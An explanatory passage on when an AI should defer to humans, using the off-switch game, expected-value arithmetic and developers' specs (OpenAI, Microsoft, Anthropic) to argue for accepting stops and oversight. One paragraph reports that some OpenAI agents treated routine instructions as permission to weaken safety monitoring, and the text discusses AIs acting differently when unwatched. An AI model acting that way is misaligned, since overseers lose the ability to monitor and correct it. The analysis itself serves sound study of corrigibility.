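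If the AI learns the right values, it does no harm when it stops deferring, because it will do what people want without asking. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how likely the AI is to learn the wrong ones. According to Arbital, every starting point anyone knows how to write down would probably lead an AI to the wrong values, however much evidence it collected. More learning would then make the AI more certain without making it right, and it would stop deferring when people most needed to correct it.

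### Deference as a standing policy

So far the robot has decided whether to defer by working out the value of each decision. People can also ask which rule they would want an AI to follow in all its decisions, given what they know about the AI. The two approaches can give different answers, because people cannot yet verify an AI's judgment.

Suppose an AI overrides people only when it is sure they are wrong. Each override produces a gain of 10 if the AI's values are sound, and a loss of 200 if its training left a flaw that nobody has noticed. The people deciding whether to allow overrides can't tell which kind of AI they have, but think there is a 10% chance it is flawed. An override then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. Allowing overrides is better than forbidding them only if the chance of a flaw is below 10/210, or about 4.8%.

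Telling an AI to override people "only when certain" would not help, since an AI with flawed values may be just as certain as one with sound values. An AI with sound values can recognize this too. It may be right in a given case, but it cannot show this to anyone, and a flawed AI in its place would reason the same way.

A second reason is that one model may run as thousands of copies, which share its mistakes. Suppose 10,000 assistants each receive one request of a kind they have a 1% chance of misjudging. If their errors are independent, about 100 will misjudge it. If they are copies of one model, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that all 10,000 will. The average number of errors is the same, but when the copies fail, they make about a hundred times as many errors as the independent assistants typically do. A person who notices the problem after ten cases can prevent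 the other 9,990 if the copies accept correction.

Some harms also cannot be undone. In an example that Neth takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If people wrongly refuse the plan, the AI can propose it again next year, but if the AI wrongly goes ahead, nobody can reverse it. In the earlier table, a robot that was 99% sure should defer only if people's error rate, e, was less than 2%, assuming a wrong refusal lost the whole gain of 10. If people can reconsider the next day and the delay loses only 1, deferring is worth 9.9 − 1.19e, and the robot should defer if e is below about 17%.

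This last argument can favor acting over deferring when delay would cause permanent harm. An AI may have only two minutes to close a floodgate, and a person who tells it not to cannot reverse that decision once the time has passed.

### How developers write the rule

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, expects models to infer what people want but limits how they act on those inferences. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, but must also remain faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them,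 and users direct the work within both. A new passage in the Spec covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone wants.

OpenAI had already ruled out a broader reading of that task in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), which describes benefiting humanity as the company's aim and not as a goal for its models to pursue on their own. A model that did pursue it independently would be in the same position as the AI with the climate plan.

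A model that infers what people want may also infer consent that nobody gave. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. This mistake can't arise in the off-switch game, because the person answers a direct question about one action. With a real instruction, the model also has to judge how much the person has agreed to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new version's examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

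Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 gives the model less discretion. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document about keeping humans in control, meant to guide the company's models from 2027. The trade magazine THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. In the game's terms, the robot must accept a payoff of 0 even when it is sure that U is positive.

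In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give a very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Much as in the override example, the reason is that training is imperfect and a model could have mistaken values without knowing it. Claude may still argue, or refuse to take part in something it finds seriously wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or resist shutdown to get its way.

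The constitution thus lets Claude decline an action on its own judgment, which is the robot's option worth 0 in the game, but doesn't let it go ahead with an action after the people responsible have said stop. A refusal can still do harm, for example to someone who needed the help, but it leaves other people free to act. The game also assumes that only the person's wishes matter. A right to refuse gives everyone else some protection when the person giving the orders wants something harmful.

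### What a fixed rule gives up

An AI that always defers will sometimes miss clear gains. If the robot in the table really is right 99% of the time and the person errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 8.9 and acting is worth 9.7. Over 1,000 such decisions, always deferring loses about 800, and everyone involved could see afterwards that the robot should have acted. Deferring also gives little protection if the person approves nearly everything, as the people checking a coding agent's commands did.

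How much is lost by deferring depends on whether the AI must ask permission for every action or only stop when told to. Asking takes up people's time even when nothing is wrong. Accepting a stop takes up almost none, because people seldom give one. If they stop one action in 1,000, and half of those stops are mistakes that each lose 10 units of value, the average loss is 0.005 units per action. An AI can therefore do routine work without asking and still let people switch it off. The arguments about unverified values and permanent harm mainly support accepting stops, and they give little reason to make a person approve every calendar entry.

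A fixed rule must also specify whom to obey. Milli and colleagues note that a self-driving car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who has pressed the wrong button. The developer can decide in advance who may take the wheel, so that the car doesn't have to judge whether its owner is being rational when the owner gives an order.

The case for a strict rule weakens as people find better ways to check an AI's values, and Anthropic says it expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. A good record is useful evidence for that trust only if the AI behaves the same way when nobody is watching. Meanwhile, developers can allow more discretion where mistakes do less damage. In the override example, with a possible loss of 200, letting the AI use its own judgment was worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw was below 4.8%. If the worst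 mistake loses only 20, that threshold rises to a third.
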